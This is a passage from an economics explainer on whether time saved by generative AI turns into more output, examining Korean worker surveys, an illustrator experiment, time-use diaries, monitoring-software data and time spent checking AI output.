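Finally, the rule can't account for entirely new work. A task that nobody did before AI has no cost share, so the formula gives it zero weight, however valuable it is.

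## A Korean survey that asked about both time and output

Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers aged 15 to 64 online from 19 May to 17 June 2025 and found almost no relation between time saved and output. The average time saving among AI users was 3.8%. Those who saved the most time didn't report a bigger rise in output than those who saved the least.

The correlation between the two answers was 0.008. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the two numbers don't tend to rise or fall together. It may be true that hardly any of the saved time became output, but the survey is much weaker evidence for this than the low correlation makes it seem.

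### The two questions

Suh and Oh recruited extra people from small occupations, such as skilled farm work, so they could compare many kinds of job. They weighted the answers to match the Korean workforce by occupation, age and gender. The results on output come from about 1,800 people who had used AI in the past week.

Each worker picked their main tasks from a list written for their occupation, such as coding for IT staff or driving for transport workers. For each task, they said how AI had changed the time it took, for example by cutting half an hour a day, five days a week. Suh and Oh divided the weekly change by the person's active hours. For someone with 38 active hours a week, saving two and a half hours is a 6.6% time saving.

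Going through tasks one at a time probably helps people remember. The answers also look sensible. The average time saving was largest for problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, and was 9.8% for preparing teaching materials. A few tasks took longer with AI, mostly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints.

Workers also answered the output question separately for each task, with the amount before AI set at 100. The answers could miss some extra work. Suppose a consultant drafts her usual number of reports an hour faster and spends the hour calling clients. If client calls weren't among the main tasks she picked, her output appears unchanged. The researchers then averaged the output answers across each worker's tasks. If every task counts equally, a 30% rise in a task that takes two hours a week adds as much to a worker's score as a 30% rise in one that takes twenty.

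### A slope of zero

A correlation doesn't show how much extra output goes with each saved hour. For the Bank of Korea's Issue Note 2026-12, *Does AI Adoption Raise Productivity?*, Suh and colleagues estimated this with a regression on 1,801 AI users from the same survey:

output growth = α + β × time saving + other characteristics

Output growth and time saving are both percentages, and α is a constant. The slope, β, is how much more output grows for each extra percentage point of time saved. It should be about 1 if everyone put all their saved time back into the same tasks, and about 0 if nobody did. The other characteristics include occupation, industry, age, education and income, so the regression compares workers who are otherwise similar.

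The estimate of β was 0.011, with a standard error of 0.166, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.34. At face value, this rules out full pass-through to output, and even pass-through of one half. The February paper gave an almost identical slope of 0.000, with a standard error of 0.162, but it used the same survey, so it isn't independent evidence.

Suh and Oh also compared individual tasks instead of whole workers. This should be a more direct test, because someone who drafts faster can write more drafts. Across 5,769 tasks the slope was −0.22 with a standard error of 0.87, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.9 to 1.5. That range includes both zero and full pass-through.

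### What bad guesses do to the slope

The narrower interval, from −0.31 to 0.34, excludes full pass-through only if people reported their time savings accurately. Suppose every saved hour becomes output, but many people misjudge how much time they saved. The workers who report large savings will then include some who saved a lot and some who guessed too high. Those who guessed too high produce little extra, which lowers the average output of everyone who reported a large saving and flattens the slope.

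If the errors are random, the size of this effect is

measured slope = reliability × true slope

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences in time saved. If the true slope were 1, the estimated slope would be 0.3 with a reliability of 0.3, which is inside the interval, and 0.5 with a reliability of 0.5, which is outside it.

The errors have this effect only if they differ between people. If everyone overstated their saving by 5 percentage points, the average would be wrong but the slope would stay the same. Control variables can increase the effect, because they remove some real differences, such as office workers saving more time than cleaners, but leave the random errors in.

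The reliability of these answers is unknown. Most of the savings were small, and a few percent of a working week is hard to notice, so a reliability of 0.3 is possible. But the answers did contain some real information. People who used AI for more hours reported larger savings, as did people with fewer years in their job, which fits other research finding that AI helps beginners most. People who reported larger savings also reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction.

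Even if the answers had a reliability of only 0.3, full pass-through should have produced a slope of about 0.3, but the estimated slope was 0.011. Full pass-through could be true only if the answers were both unreliable and drawn from a somewhat unlucky sample. The survey could much more easily have missed a true slope of 0.5.

Some errors would instead make the slope too steep. A person who is enthusiastic about AI may exaggerate both the time it saves and the extra work it allows. If the sample included many such people, the true slope could even be negative.

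### More output or fewer hours

The slope has a problem even if everyone answers accurately, because any gain that the report writer from the first section uses to cut her hours can't also go toward more output.

So among workers whom AI helps equally, the ones who cut their hours most will have the smallest rise in output. But AI helps some workers much more than others, and those it helps most can do both. The two patterns work against each other and can cancel out completely, as in this made-up group of four:

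| Worker | Gain in output per hour | Cut in hours | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| D | 22% | 10% | 10% |

The correlation between the cut in hours and the growth in output is exactly zero here. Yet half the workers produce more, and output is up 5% on average.

Whether this happened in the Korean survey depends on how people understood the question about time. Our report writer might have described how much less time the same reports take her, regardless of how she used the time saved. The slope would then be a fair measure of pass-through. Or she might have described how much her weekly hours on reports had changed, and answered "not at all" if she was now writing 13.3 reports in the same hours.

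The example of half an hour less each day sounds more like a change in weekly hours. Suh and Oh also treat the answers this way when they describe the 3.8% as a fall in active working time. The 3.8% would then be only the net reduction in time spent on these tasks. Someone who used the whole speedup to do more of the same task would appear to have saved no time, and the slope would no longer measure pass-through.

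A correlation also can't show whether output rose on average. If almost every user produced about 10% more, regardless of how much time they saved, the correlation would still be close to zero. The average change in output would be easy to calculate from the survey, but neither the February paper nor the June note gives it. For judging whether AI users produce more, that average would be more useful than anything the researchers published about output, though it would still rely on workers' own judgement of what AI had changed.

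### Did a third of users really produce less?

Suh and Oh report that 36.1% of users said their output had fallen, which is strange. If AI had really reduced output for more than a third of its users, that would be a bigger finding than the lack of a correlation.

Some of the declines may be real. Of the people who reported a decline, 40.4% said they weren't yet used to AI. People also sometimes keep using a tool that slows them down, as METR's developers did. Output on one task could also fall because a worker has shifted to other work. For example, an analyst who hands routine summaries to AI might write fewer herself and spend more time with clients.

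But some people may have thought the question was about their workload. The Korean note's term for output, 업무처리량, literally means the amount of work handled. A worker who feels that AI now does a fifth of her job could easily answer 80 to mean that she has less to do, even if the same amount of work gets finished.

This misreading would greatly affect the slope, because among the people who made it, those who saved the most time would give the lowest answers. Suppose a quarter of users at every level of time saving answered this way, so that someone who saved 10% of her time put her output at 90. If the slope for the whole group is zero, the slope for the other three quarters must be one third (0.75 × 1/3 − 0.25 × 1 = 0). So a fairly common misreading could hide a substantial pass-through from time saved to output.

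The 40.4% who blamed inexperience seem to have understood the question, unless they were picking the closest available reason. Suh and colleagues warn in the June note that the output answers may contain errors and biases, but they don't discuss whether workers misunderstood the question. Asking about something workers can count, such as how many reports they finished last week, would avoid much of the confusion.

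### The self-employed and other exceptions

An average slope of zero could also mix workers who turn saved time into output with workers who don't. Suh and colleagues tested this by letting the slope differ between groups. They report that the self-employed, professionals, people under 40 and heavy AI users gained more output from each percentage point of time saved.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in slope | Standard error |
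|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | Employees | +1.05 | 0.45 |
| Professionals | Office workers | +0.68 | 0.31 |
| Aged 15–29 | Aged 50–64 | +0.58 | 0.35 |
| Aged 30–39 | Aged 50–64 | +0.56 | 0.31 |
| Heavier half of AI users | Lighter half | +0.49 | 0.28 |

The +1.05 for the self-employed means that their slope is 1.05 higher than that of similar employees, so it doesn't by itself show full pass-through. The reference group in this regression is women aged 50 to 64 with no more than a high school education, who have office jobs in manufacturing, use AI relatively little and haven't been in their jobs for long. Their slope is −0.775, so each percentage point of time saved goes with about 0.8% less output. With a standard error of 0.591, this isn't clearly different from zero.

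If she were self-employed but otherwise the same, her slope would be −0.775 + 1.048, or 0.27. It would be −0.10 if she were a professional instead of an office worker, and −0.28 if she were a heavy AI user. None of these slopes is close to full pass-through.

Combining characteristics gives much higher slopes. If she were a self-employed professional, her slope would be 0.95. If she were also in her thirties and a heavy user, it would be 2.0, or about twice the output that the saved time could produce. The regression gets these figures by adding the differences together, and few people in the sample may have that last combination. Suh and colleagues also don't give standard errors for these sums, so we can't tell whether the slope in any of the groups is clearly above zero. The regression is better evidence that the groups differ than that saved time raised output in any of them.

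Some of the differences may be flukes. The researchers estimated 32 of them, and about three should pass a 10% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Seven passed, including one for workers in electricity and gas supply, whose slope was 0.90 higher than in manufacturing. The note does not explain that difference. The results for younger workers and heavy users are among the weaker ones, passing the 10% threshold but not the usual 5%.

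Still, pass-through probably does vary. When the slopes were allowed to differ, the regression explained 19% of the variation in output growth, up from 3%, after adjusting for the number of variables. A few workers with extreme answers could have contributed to that increase, but it is large.

The result for the self-employed is the largest and makes the most sense, because they usually keep the money from any extra work and can decide what to do next. Samil Oh, in Asia Business Daily's *Three Years After ChatGPT Launch*, takes the exceptions as evidence that AI's effect may depend more on incentives and the structure of work than on the technology.

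The survey didn't assign anyone to be self-employed or to use AI heavily, so other explanations are possible. A shop owner whose business is growing for other reasons may credit AI. Someone with a lot of work has more reason to spend hours using AI, so a heavy workload might explain both the heavy use and the rising output.

### Leisure or workflow

The February paper and the June note use the same survey and share two authors, but they explain the missing output differently. In February, Suh and Oh concluded that workers had mainly used the time they saved for leisure on the job. In June, Suh and colleagues put more weight on how companies organise and reward work.

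The direct evidence for leisure is fairly limited. Suh and Oh found that AI increased the share of work time that users spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about 31 minutes in a 40-hour week. AI saved users about an hour and a half, so leisure accounts for roughly a third of the time saved. Suh and Oh didn't track the other hour, which may have gone into different tasks, better work or a shorter week.

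Satisfaction also rose with time saved, even among workers who reported the same change in output. This could be because they were enjoying an easier week or just because they were glad to spend less time on dull tasks.

Suh and Oh support the leisure explanation with an economic model. In it, workers care about three things: what they can buy, their leisure, and how fulfilling their tasks are. AI changes a worker's efficiency at a task from τ to

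(1 + α)τ − κ

where α is the speedup and κ is the loss from writing prompts, checking the results and coordinating with others. If κ is larger than ατ, AI makes her slower, which would explain the users who reported spending more time. If it's smaller, she gets more done in an hour, and this pulls her in two directions. Working another hour achieves more than it used to, which is a reason to work more. But she can also get the same amount done in less time, which is a reason to rest.

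Which of these is stronger depends on her *labour supply elasticity*, meaning how much more she would choose to work if work paid better. Suh and Oh argue that salaried employees with fixed amounts of work typically have a low elasticity, so they use the time they save to rest. If this is right, workers with a high elasticity should turn more of their saved time into output.

The June regression suggests the opposite. The slope was 0.77 lower (standard error 0.35) for workers in the upper half for labour supply elasticity than for those in the lower half. This result is about as strong statistically as the one for professionals, but the note shows it only in a chart and a table.

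This result may be one of the flukes. Or people who respond strongly to pay may also respond strongly when extra work is unpaid. A salaried worker who gets nothing for a second report has little reason to write one, and someone who cares a lot about what her effort earns may be the first to stop. That explanation would fit the June note's argument about incentives, but not the February model's prediction.

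Suh and colleagues argued in June that extra work often brings too little reward, so workers take a break or settle for a good-enough result. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues with professional illustrators. AI improved the quality of what the illustrators could make in a given time, but it made further effort less worthwhile. Many spent less time on their work, and some ended up with worse pictures.

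The other part of their explanation is that AI has sped up individual tasks while bottlenecks such as approvals remain. AI saved more than 20% of the time on only 4.4% of tasks in the survey. Many companies may have had nobody trying to change the process, because workers had taken up AI on their own. About 52% of workers had used AI for their job by mid-2025, but a 2024 survey of businesses found that only 9.6% of firms had adopted it.

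This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Suh and colleagues point out that time savings were linked to more output among the self-employed and professionals, who have more control over how they work. But self-employed people also have a stronger incentive to produce more, so the comparison can't show whether control or incentive matters. Neither publication reports how long workers spent waiting for colleagues, which would test the explanation more directly.

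The explanations for idle time also overlap. An employee waiting for an approval may well describe the wait as free time, and the survey would then count it as on-the-job leisure.

### A larger saving a year later

The Bank of Korea ran a larger survey of 16,342 workers in August and September 2026. *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (Lee, 2026) reports that AI users now saved 9.2% of their working time, or about 3.7 hours in a 40-hour week. Time saved had a correlation of 0.08 with growth in the volume of work and 0.09 with improvements in quality.

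These are still weak correlations, but with thousands of AI users in the sample, 0.08 is unlikely to be chance alone. The slope is the correlation multiplied by how widely the output answers vary compared with the time savings, so a correlation of 0.08 doesn't mean that 8% of the saved time became output. Judging by the standard errors in the February paper, output answers varied about twice as much as time savings in 2025. If that is still roughly true, the slope is about 0.16. With a reliability of one half, the true slope would be about 0.3.

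That estimate is rough, and the problems with the 2025 questions could affect it too. A few enthusiasts who exaggerate both their time savings and their output could also produce a correlation this small. Still, it would be wrong to treat the correlation of 0.08 as another finding of zero.

In the new survey, 33.8% of respondents said they put the time they saved into their core work and 29.3% into additional work, according to *AI 썼더니 1년 새 업무 단축 시간 2.4배 확대* ("Time saved with AI grows 2.4-fold in a year"; 손, 2026). Only 10.0% chose on-the-job leisure, 6.3% personal errands and 2.3% leaving early. Employees may not want to admit to idling, but these answers make it harder to believe that leisure is the main use of saved time.

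They are also hard to reconcile with the weak correlation. If nearly three in ten people use saved time for additional work, larger savings should go with noticeably more output, at least among them. Perhaps the output question often doesn't measure the additional work, like the consultant's client calls. People may also count answering more emails as additional work, or do less of it than they think.

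Suh and Oh had expected output to catch up as workers got more used to AI. The Bank surveyed 2,024 people in both years, and those who had just started using AI for work in 2026 saved about as much time as those who had used it since 2025. Training made no clear difference either. Oh thinks the larger savings probably came from better AI models. Experience apparently didn't make workers faster, but it might still help them turn the saved time into output, which this comparison didn't cover.

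## Saved time kept as slack, and the evidence that hours grow instead

Whether a worker keeps a saved hour for herself depends largely on what she would gain by working it. Economic theory allows for either outcome, and the evidence is mixed. Illustrators stopped work earlier when they had AI, but Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI reported longer working weeks after ChatGPT came out.

### What the contract rewards

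As in the Korean model, a worker who gets faster has one reason to work more and another to rest. If she earns by output, each hour of leisure now costs her more in lost pay, which gives her a reason to work more (the *substitution effect*). But she is also better off, and people who are better off usually want more free time (the *income effect*).

Suppose the report writer from the first section earns $160 per report. Ten reports in 40 hours bring in $1,600, or $40 an hour. With AI, a report takes 3 hours and she earns $53 an hour. If ε is her labour supply elasticity (roughly, the percentage change in her hours when her hourly earnings rise by 1%), her new working week is

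active hours = 40 × (4/3)^ε

If ε is zero, the two effects cancel and she writes 13.3 reports in her usual 40 hours. She stops at 10 reports only if ε is −1, meaning that she wants exactly $1,600 a week, which would be unusual.

Suppose instead that she has a salary of $1,600 and a quota of 10 reports. She earns nothing for an eleventh report, so she gives up no income by resting, and there is no substitution effect. She writes 10 reports in 30 hours whatever her elasticity is. If she has to stay at her desk for 40 hours, the other 10 hours become on-the-job leisure.

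| Contract | ε | Active hours | Reports | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 per report | +0.2 | 42.4 | 14.1 | $2,260 |
| $160 per report | 0 | 40 | 13.3 | $2,133 |
| $160 per report | −0.2 | 37.8 | 12.6 | $2,014 |
| $160 per report | −1 | 30 | 10 | $1,600 |
| Salary with a quota of 10 | any | 30 | 10 | $1,600 |

Few salaried jobs are this clear-cut. She might write an eleventh report because she wants a promotion, fears losing her job, or just likes writing reports. In *But I Like Doing This!*, Gans models workers who enjoy some of their tasks and voluntarily spend unpaid time on them.

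### Why she might not tell her manager

Her manager could offer a bonus of $90 for each extra report, or $30 for each spare hour. But taking the bonus would show the manager that a report now takes her 3 hours. If the manager then raised the quota to 13 for the same salary, her active week would go from 30 hours to 39. Keeping quiet saves her nine hours a week, or over 400 hours a year, and a few weeks of bonuses wouldn't make up for that.

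Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Employers raise targets after good results, so workers hold back. Being paid per report doesn't fully protect her either. If her employer cut the rate from $160 to $120 per report, she would need to write 13.3 reports to earn the same $1,600, which would take her the same 40 hours as before. She has a good reason to reveal the time she saves only if she trusts her employer not to raise the quota or cut the rate.

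Some workers do report higher demands. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans with full-time computer-based jobs. Among those who used AI, 46% said their employers expected them to handle more after they started using it, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). A Chinese painter interviewed for *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) could make three pictures a day with AI, but said "my salary has barely changed".

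This shows that the fear is reasonable, but not that workers act on it. It is hard to find out how many people hide the time they save, because someone who hides it from her manager may not mention it in a survey either.

### Illustrators who stopped early

In the report example, AI makes each hour of work more valuable, because the next hour goes into a new report. If there is only one thing to work on, AI can also make further work less valuable. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 219 professional and student artists. Each artist illustrated two short passages from novels and had up to 150 minutes for each. For the second picture, 168 artists could use an AI image generator, while a randomly chosen control group of 51 drew both without AI.

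Every artist received 100 yuan and a chance at a prize. Each round had one prize of 10,000 yuan, two of 5,000 and five of 2,000. The artists could stop whenever they liked. Most recorded their work on video, so experts could rate the unfinished pictures as they stood at 15-minute intervals without knowing who had used AI.

With AI, the average picture scored 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. After about an hour, more work on the AI-assisted pictures brought no clear improvement, while pictures drawn without AI kept improving for about two hours. Among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the difference in quality between pictures made with and without AI was no longer statistically significant.

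Access to AI cut the time illustrators spent by 24 minutes on average, and 77% of them spent less time than they had on their first picture. Most worked until the time limit without AI, but many stopped after about an hour when they had it.

Artists were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had improved the picture only a little, and this relationship was about equally strong with and without AI. They apparently followed the same rule and reached the stopping point sooner with AI, so AI doesn't seem to have made them less willing to work.

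Average quality rose slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of the illustrators produced a worse picture with AI, and that most of these had also worked for less time. But some of them would probably have done worse on their second picture anyway, since even in the control group the scores for the two pictures had a correlation of only 0.43. The shorter working time is more convincing because the researchers could compare it directly with the control group.

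Since everyone drew exactly two pictures, the experiment can't show whether saved time becomes more output. If the artists could have started another paid picture after an hour, many might have kept working. They could also leave once they had finished, whereas an office worker may have to stay until five. The result applies best to people with one fixed piece of work and nothing in particular to do next.

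Chen and colleagues offered everyone the same terms, so their study also cannot show how much the contract matters. A direct test would randomly assign people to be paid per picture or a flat fee, or to work toward different targets.

### Time freed at home

At home, no employer can raise the quota, so people can use the time they save as they like. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied web browsing on home devices in more than 200,000 American households (according to Stanford, 2026) from 2021 to 2024.

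The economists had a language model sort websites by purpose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, search engines such as Google counted as productive, Instagram and the sports site ESPN as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. Productive browsing included planning a trip or looking for a job.

People who choose to use ChatGPT may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The economists instead used each household's browsing before ChatGPT existed to predict how likely that household was to adopt it, then compared households with different predictions. This works only if the old browsing habits affected later changes in leisure solely through ChatGPT, which nobody can fully check.

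Blank and colleagues found that adopting ChatGPT substantially increased leisure browsing and left the time spent on productive tasks unchanged. They inferred from the sites people visited just before and after ChatGPT that people used it mainly for digital chores. They conclude that people did these chores more efficiently and spent the time they saved on leisure. They estimate from their model that AI made people 76% to 176% more efficient at these chores.

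That range comes from a model of how people divide their time, not from timing any chores. It's also a little odd that productive browsing didn't fall while leisure browsing rose, because the extra leisure time had to come from somewhere else. ChatGPT may have replaced phone calls or trips to a shop, or people may have watched less television, and browsing data can't distinguish the two.

These results show what people do when they keep the whole gain, which is not quite an employee's situation. The evidence from workplaces is more limited. In Suh and Oh's survey, on-the-job leisure accounted for only about a third of the time saved. *Workers are using AI to sneak out for spin classes* (Royle, 2026) reports on research from the video-meeting company Zoom, in which workers got back about 30 minutes a day and mostly used it to leave their desks. Zoom sells AI tools for work, so it benefits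 if people believe such tools save time. In the Hubstaff poll, only 26% of AI users said they had put saved time into extra tasks, but the other 74% weren't necessarily resting.

### Longer weeks in jobs open to AI

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found that working time went up. They compared 2022 with 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people record one full day in a diary. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, or how much of the work ChatGPT could help with.

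Weekly work rose 3.75 hours more, and leisure fell 3.85 hours more, in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking than in one at the 25th. The difference in work is about 11% of the sample's average work week of 35.2 hours.

That is a very large effect for 2023. Even in late 2024, only about a quarter of employed Americans used generative AI for their job in a given week. Even if use was 40 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each additional user would have had to work over nine hours more a week to account for the whole difference. Employers may have started to expect more from people who didn't use AI too, but it seems more likely that something else also lengthened the working week in these jobs. The economists allowed for changes within each industry and state, but not for every change that affected desk jobs in particular.

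The sample also includes some unemployed people, listed under their last occupation, so part of the rise could come from people finding work rather than from longer days.

Jiang and colleagues also studied 2004 to 2023, measuring exposure by how closely an occupation's tasks matched important AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more when they compared each occupation with itself over time. Leaving out the unemployed didn't change the basic result. These smaller numbers are easier to believe, but most of the period came before generative AI, so they are about AI in a much broader sense.

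To explain the longer hours, the economists use a model of incentives by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employer pays a fixed sum plus a share *b* of the value of what the worker produces. In a simple version, she chooses

active hours = *b* × *m* / *c*

where *m* is the value that another hour of work adds, and *c* is how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. If AI raises *m*, she works longer, as long as *b* is above zero. On a plain salary *b* is zero, so a higher *m* gives her no reason to go beyond her quota. For the illustrators, AI lowered *m* after the first hour.

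Employers tend to keep *b* low when they can't distinguish effort from luck, because a worker with a high *b* can lose pay through no fault of her own. Monitoring makes effort easier to see, so employers can reward it more. AI can help employers monitor workers, for example by recording and rating what they do on their computers.

Jiang and colleagues tested the monitoring part of the theory on 65 occupations that people could do from home. After the move to remote work in 2020, the workweek grew by about 2.2 hours more in occupations highly exposed to AI monitoring than in those with low exposure. The self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such rise. This is the closest the study comes to varying incentives, but monitoring was not randomly assigned, and only about a tenth of the people surveyed were self-employed.

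The simple equation leaves out the income effect, which depends on who gets the gains. If workers get them as higher pay, they can afford more leisure. If competition passes the gains on to customers, or shareholders keep them, workers have no such reason to cut their hours. In occupations where AI mostly helps people rather than replacing them, Jiang and colleagues found that the usual step up the ranking went with 2.8 more hours a week on average, but the increase was 2.9 hours smaller where employers had the most trouble keeping staff. Workers who could easily leave seem to have avoided most of the increase.

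After ChatGPT's release, work hours did not rise with AI exposure in occupations that already averaged 45 hours a week or more. Perhaps those workers were already working as many hours as they could.

### A company where AI filled the breaks

Diaries show how long people work but not what AI has to do with it. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied that directly in an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they watched people work on two days a week and interviewed about forty of them, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*

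In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three ways AI had made work more intense. People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work spread into what had been breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' example of workers writing code by hand while AI generated another version.

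Often, nobody had asked them to do more. Ye said that AI gave people a sense of momentum at the time, but that some, looking back, felt busier and less able to switch off. She also warned that extra effort can gradually become expected. This is the ratchet effect again, except that these workers had shown what they could do before anyone raised the target.

The study gives a believable account of how AI can lengthen a working day, but it can't show how common this is. It covers one company, in an industry where people are unusually keen on AI, and has no comparison group working without AI. Interviews also don't measure output. When someone takes over a colleague's task, their workload grows, but the company doesn't necessarily produce more.

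### What monitoring software recorded

The most dramatic figures come from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), which reports on computer activity from April to September 2026. ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees and measuring how AI affects their work, so it has a commercial interest in employers believing they need to measure those effects.

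The data covered 9,140 office workers at 467 companies. AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, against 7.6 hours for non-users, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). These figures measure the time from the start of the day's work to the end, including any breaks, so they aren't active hours, although Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, calls them an "active workday".

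Tech Times UK points out that people who already worked long days may have been more likely to take up AI. ActivTrak's definition of heavy users adds to the problem, because it required more than 45 minutes of AI use a day, in at least five sessions. Someone who works nine hours has more chances to reach that threshold than someone who works seven, even if AI has no effect on either of them.

A few months earlier, the same company, ActivTrak, had reported nearly the opposite. In *Moving Beyond the Hype*, Altemus (2026), who works for ActivTrak, analysed 120,620 people at 1,009 organisations up to the middle of 2026. The most intensive AI users had a workday span of 6 hours 46 minutes, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes for more moderate users. Altemus concluded that deep use of AI leads to shorter days.

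The different definitions may explain some of this conflict. Altemus's top group had to use AI applications often and spend more than 10% of their time in them. Fifty minutes of AI is 12% of a seven-hour day but 9% of a nine-hour day, so people with short days reach a percentage threshold more easily, while a threshold in minutes favours people with long days. Neither comparison shows how AI affected anyone's working hours.

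Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI avoids this problem. ActivTrak did this for 10,584 people over the 180 days before and after. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, reports that time spent on email rose by 104% and on messaging by 145%. Every category of activity rose by at least 27%.

These increases probably don't apply to the whole working day, because even a 27% increase would stretch a seven-hour day to almost nine hours. Altemus found that AI users had only 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, and ActivTrak (2025) put the difference in workday length at 8 minutes. Perhaps the categories cover only part of the day, or the software recorded more of people's activity later on. People may also start using AI because their workload is growing, in which case a before-and-after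 comparison would make AI look responsible for the extra work.

### How slack and longer days can both occur

A workday can span more hours but contain less work. Suppose an analyst used to work from 9 to 5 with an hour's break, so her day spanned 8 hours, 7 of them active. With AI, she still starts at 9, but takes three hours of breaks and sends her last prompt at 6:30 p.m. Her day now spans 9.5 hours, 6.5 of them active. Monitoring software would record a day 90 minutes longer, although she worked half an hour less.

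ActivTrak's data show that people who split a day between home and the office have the longest workday spans but the least productive time, as Altemus notes in a separate report. But this pattern can't explain all the evidence for longer hours. The time diaries exclude socialising and relaxing at work, though they count waiting. The technology workers also described fuller days as well as longer ones.

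Part of the explanation is probably that the technology workers could find new tasks for themselves, while each illustrator had only one picture to finish. A salaried employee who waits for assignments is more like the illustrators. The self-employed Koreans, whose time savings were more closely linked to output, are more like the technology workers.

Even among people in the same job, competition and monitoring can affect who keeps the time they save. A worker may be able to keep the time AI saves her while her manager doesn't know about it, then lose it once rival firms promise faster delivery or software shows how long her reports take. If so, slack would be more common soon after people start using AI and would shrink as employers respond.

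For now, both the slack and the increase in hours seem likely to be smaller than the most striking numbers suggest. In Denmark, official records show almost no change in the hours of workers who started using AI chatbots. These records could miss idle time at work and unpaid work in the evening, but they make it unlikely that paid hours have changed much.

Longer hours would also make the missing output harder to explain. If AI raised output per active hour by 10% and people worked 5% more active hours, output should rise by 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). If people are working faster and longer without finishing more, the time must be going into something that isn't counted as finished work.

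## Saved time spent on checking, new tasks and better quality

Some of that uncounted time goes into checking what AI produces, some into other tasks, and some into making the work better. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85% of chatbot users in Denmark who saved time said they put it into other tasks, and fewer than one in ten took more breaks. The three uses of saved time don't add to the number of finished reports, but they differ in value. Checking is extra work that using AI creates, while better work is a gain that doesn't show up in the number of reports. The value of other tasks depends on whether anyone needed them done.

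### How much of the saving goes into checking

Suppose AI lets the report writer draft a report in 1.5 hours instead of 4, but she also spends half an hour on prompts and an hour checking the result. Each report then takes her 3 hours, as in the first section. Her gross saving, before subtracting the prompting and checking, is 2.5 hours per report, but her net saving is only 1 hour. Over ten reports, her gross saving is 25 hours and her net saving is 10 hours.

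*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. On average, they said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. But they also spent 6.4 hours a week on what the researchers call *botsitting*, the work of making AI usable. This included 2.3 hours giving the AI background information, 2.2 hours supervising its output and 1.7 hours fixing problems.

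The net saving is 4.6 hours (11 minus 6.4) only if the 11 hours are gross. Several comments suggest that they mostly are. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* describes more than half of the 11 hours as coming back in another form. Leonardi said that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. Hinds said in an interview that workers don't count all of this time, according to Newport's summary in *AI Isn’t Breaking Work. It’s Already Broken*. If workers count some of it, the net saving is between 4.6 and 11 hours.

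The actual saving could also be much lower than 11 hours. The same workers said that AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. This may be a coincidence. But if the 11 hours were calculated this way, they are the time the automated work would have taken by hand, and the time people spend using AI still has to be subtracted.

That is a lot of time. Botsitting made up 37% of the hours workers spent on AI, so the total was about 17.3 hours a week. Another 36% went into producing work with AI, and 27% into learning the tools and building agents. The net saving therefore depends heavily on what workers had already subtracted:

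| Already subtracted from the 11 hours | Still to subtract | Net time saving |
|---|---|---|
| All time spent on AI | 0 | 11 hours |
| Everything except botsitting | 6.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Only the time producing work with AI | 11.1 hours | −0.1 hours |
| Nothing | 17.3 hours | −6.3 hours |

The last row is hard to believe. People can be wrong about whether AI saves them time, as METR's developers were, but a loss of 6.3 hours a week would be hard to miss. The third row is a bit unfair to AI, because time spent learning a tool should save time in later weeks. Still, the table shows that "11 hours saved" means very little until we know what workers were comparing.

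Even 4.6 hours is more than other surveys find. American users reported saving about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, and Korean users 3.7 hours in 2026. Part of the reason is that Hinds and colleagues surveyed only digital workers, and their sample has more senior people, technology workers and AI users than the working population. The sponsor, Glean, also has an interest in the results. It sells AI software for workplaces, and Hinds heads its Work AI Institute. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) attributes much of the lost time to AI tools that lack information about the company using them, the problem Glean's product is supposed to solve.

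Not all of the 6.4 hours is extra work created by AI, either. Even without AI, the report writer would have looked up last year's figures and reread her draft. If her estimate of the gross saving covers only drafting, only the *additional* time spent on preparation and checking should be subtracted from it. Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent a larger share of their AI time on botsitting than workers who saw little benefit (40% against 33%). They may have benefited more because they checked AI's output properly, or they may have used it for harder work that needed more checking.

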